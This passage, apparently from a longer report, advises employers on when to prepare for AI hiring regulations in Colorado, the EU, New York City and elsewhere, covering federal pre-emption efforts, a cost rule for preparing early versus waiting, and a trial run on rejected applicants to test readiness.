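|---|---|---|
| List of AI tools and the decisions they influence | Yes | Every law in this field |
| Records of scores and decisions | Yes | California, New York City's audit, AI Act |
| Notices to applicants and staff | Yes, with new wording | New York City, Illinois, California, AI Act |
| Human review of rejections | Yes, where commercially reasonable | GDPR, California |
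| Risk-management programme | No | Partly useful for the AI Act's oversight duty |
| Yearly impact assessments | No | A starting point for the assessments the GDPR requires for risky uses of data |

Law firms' summaries can mislead an employer about which earlier compliance work to discard. Lowenstein Sandler lists notice before a decision among the duties that no longer apply, while Constangy and Proskauer describe a notice duty under the new act. The act does require notice, so an employer should rewrite its old notice rather than delete it.

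Early preparation for the AI Act kept more of its value than early preparation for Colorado's law, because the amendment to the Act postponed the deadline for deployers of HR systems but left their main duties in place. A German subsidiary that had trained people to oversee the ranking tool by August 2026 was sixteen months early. It lost what it spent running the process during those months, or less if it paused the process. The Colorado employer had prepared impact assessments for requirements that the state has since dropped.

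Employers that had chosen the strictest American rule, arguably Colorado's in 2025, as their national standard were in a worse position. A firm that had built yearly impact assessments into hiring in all fifty states would now have to decide whether to keep them without a legal requirement. A similar question arises with the new act, which Proskauer suggests employers consider applying uniformly across the United States. A firm that left Colorado to avoid the 2024 act would have fared worst, because it would have paid to escape a law that never took effect and could not easily reverse the move.

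### Federal attempts to override state laws

American employers also have to consider whether the federal government will override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. Congress has not done so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on enforcing such laws. Rep. Matsui's office (2025) cited that vote in a letter opposing another attempt.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the other methods the administration then tried. President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations for a national standard. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, asked for comments on a proposed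 statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

None of these is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. Its argument about the president is strong, because an executive order can't repeal a state law. But the federal government can still challenge a state law in court, as it did in Colorado, and the threat of losing money may persuade legislators to weaken a law.

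Bills in Congress have become narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they followed it with the FRONTIER Act, which proposes audits and transparency reports for companies developing the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

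The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would keep states' rules for deployers and users, so an employer's duties in Colorado would be largely unchanged. In November Trahan went further and proposed that any state law more protective than the bill should stay in force. Broadband Breakfast expects the House, which Democrats will control from January, to take up a version rewritten along these lines.

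The bill could still affect employers through their vendors. If courts read "developer" broadly, it might block some of the documentation that Colorado requires vendors to provide. An employer that substantially modifies a tool can itself count as a developer under Colorado's act. For an ordinary employer deciding what to do this month, xAI's request for an injunction creates more immediate uncertainty than anything in Congress.

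### A rule for when to start

The choice between preparing now and waiting can be written as a simple rule. Let *C* be the cost of preparing now and *p* the probability that the law arrives. If the firm waits and the law does arrive, it pays *C* × (1 + *r*), where *r* covers the extra cost of haste and any penalties. If the law doesn't arrive, it pays nothing. On average, waiting costs *p* × *C* × (1 + *r*), so it is cheaper when

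*p* × (1 + *r*) < 1

In an invented example, preparing now costs €300,000 and waiting would add 60% to the bill, so *r* is 0.6. If the law has a 50% chance of taking effect, *p* × (1 + *r*) is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8, and waiting costs €240,000 on average, €60,000 less than preparing now. If the chance is 90%, the result is 1.44, and waiting costs €432,000 on average, €132,000 more than preparing now. The two options cost the same on average when the chance is 62.5%.

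The extra cost *r* differs between laws. A firm facing large fines and a shortage of consultants might set *r* at 2, which would justify preparing for a law with only a one-in-three chance of taking effect. In Colorado, the enforcement pause and the usual 60 days to fix a violation keep *r* low for now. An employer that looked only at New York City's record of enforcing its audit law might set *r* close to zero.

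The rule assumes that a law either takes effect or is dropped, which describes Colorado's impact assessments better than the EU's delay. When lawmakers only move a date, a firm that prepared early still has what it built, so the rule overstates how wasteful it is to prepare early. For a system already in use in the EU, *p* also depends on whether someone substantially modifies it after December 2027, which may be the vendor's decision.

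### Applying the rule to each step

The decision to take a particular step early should depend on how likely the firm is to need that step under any law. Even if Colorado's legislature repealed its new act next year, the example firm would still need a list of its AI tools for at least New York and Germany.

Suppose €180,000 of the €300,000 pays for steps useful under almost every version of these laws, with a 95% chance that the firm will need them. The other €120,000 pays for steps tied to one law, with a 50% chance. Using the same *r*:

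| Plan | Shared steps | Steps tied to one law | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do everything now | €180,000 | €120,000 | €300,000 |
| Wait on everything | €273,600 | €96,000 | €369,600 |
| Do the shared steps now and wait on the rest | €180,000 | €96,000 | €276,000 |

Shared steps include the inventory, the logs, a basic notice and a working process for human review. If the notice has separate local sections, lawyers need to rewrite only those when a law changes. An employer can also make the human reviewer's instructions and deadlines settings that it can change without rewriting the software.

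Some work applies to only one law, such as formatting an audit for New York, meeting Colorado's deadlines for answering requests, or writing documents to match a draft EU standard. A firm can leave this work until the text is final if it has reserved the staff and budget to finish it quickly.

Some steps can't be put off, even if the firm is willing to pay more later. A firm that didn't log its tool's scores in 2026 can't create the logs in 2027, and without them it can't check whether the tool treated women and men alike. Spending more also can't always speed up negotiations with a works council. If the German talks take eight months, as in the earlier example, the firm has to begin by early April 2027 to finish before 2 December. It can't wait to see whether the EU moves the date again, since in 2026 firms got legal certainty only six days before the deadline.

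### What the rule leaves out

Like the earlier rule for separate versions, this one counts only the firm's costs. Suppose the German subsidiary receives 9,000 applications a year, or 12,000 during the sixteen-month delay, and that proper human oversight would catch a wrong rejection in one of every 200 applications. Waiting until December 2027 would leave 60 people wrongly rejected, and their losses would not affect *C* or *r* unless they sued and won.

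Waiting also makes sense only for duties that haven't started. The GDPR, the German works council's rights, New York City's audit law, Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI and the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work already apply. A headline about a delay to "the AI Act" could lead a manager to stop work on duties that the delay doesn't affect. Listing each duty with its own start date and marking those already in force would help prevent this.

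Firms that wait may also influence the law. If most employers are unprepared, their trade associations can truthfully tell legislators that the deadline is unrealistic, which makes a delay more likely and benefits the firms that prepared least. No good evidence shows that this decided either case in 2026, and the EU's stated reasons concerned standards and authorities rather than employers. But an employer estimating *p* should consider that its competitors are making the same estimate, and that their decisions may affect *p*.

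### Testing readiness

An employer will learn more from a trial on real cases than from asking its departments whether they are ready, because their answers will mostly reflect how confident they feel. The example firm could take 20 Denver applicants it rejected last month after the ranking tool scored them low. For each, HR would try to find the score, write the explanation, retrieve the applicant's data and arrange a human review.

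The trial would probably expose missing records before it exposed any legal problem. It would also show how much work is involved. If each case takes five hours and the firm rejects 60 Colorado applicants a month in this way, the work comes to 300 hours a month, or almost two full-time people. The total should be lower because not every applicant will ask for a review, but the firm has to send the explanation to all 60. HR can then time the fixes for whatever failed and count back from 1 January, or from December 2027 for the German subsidiary, to find the latest date it can start.
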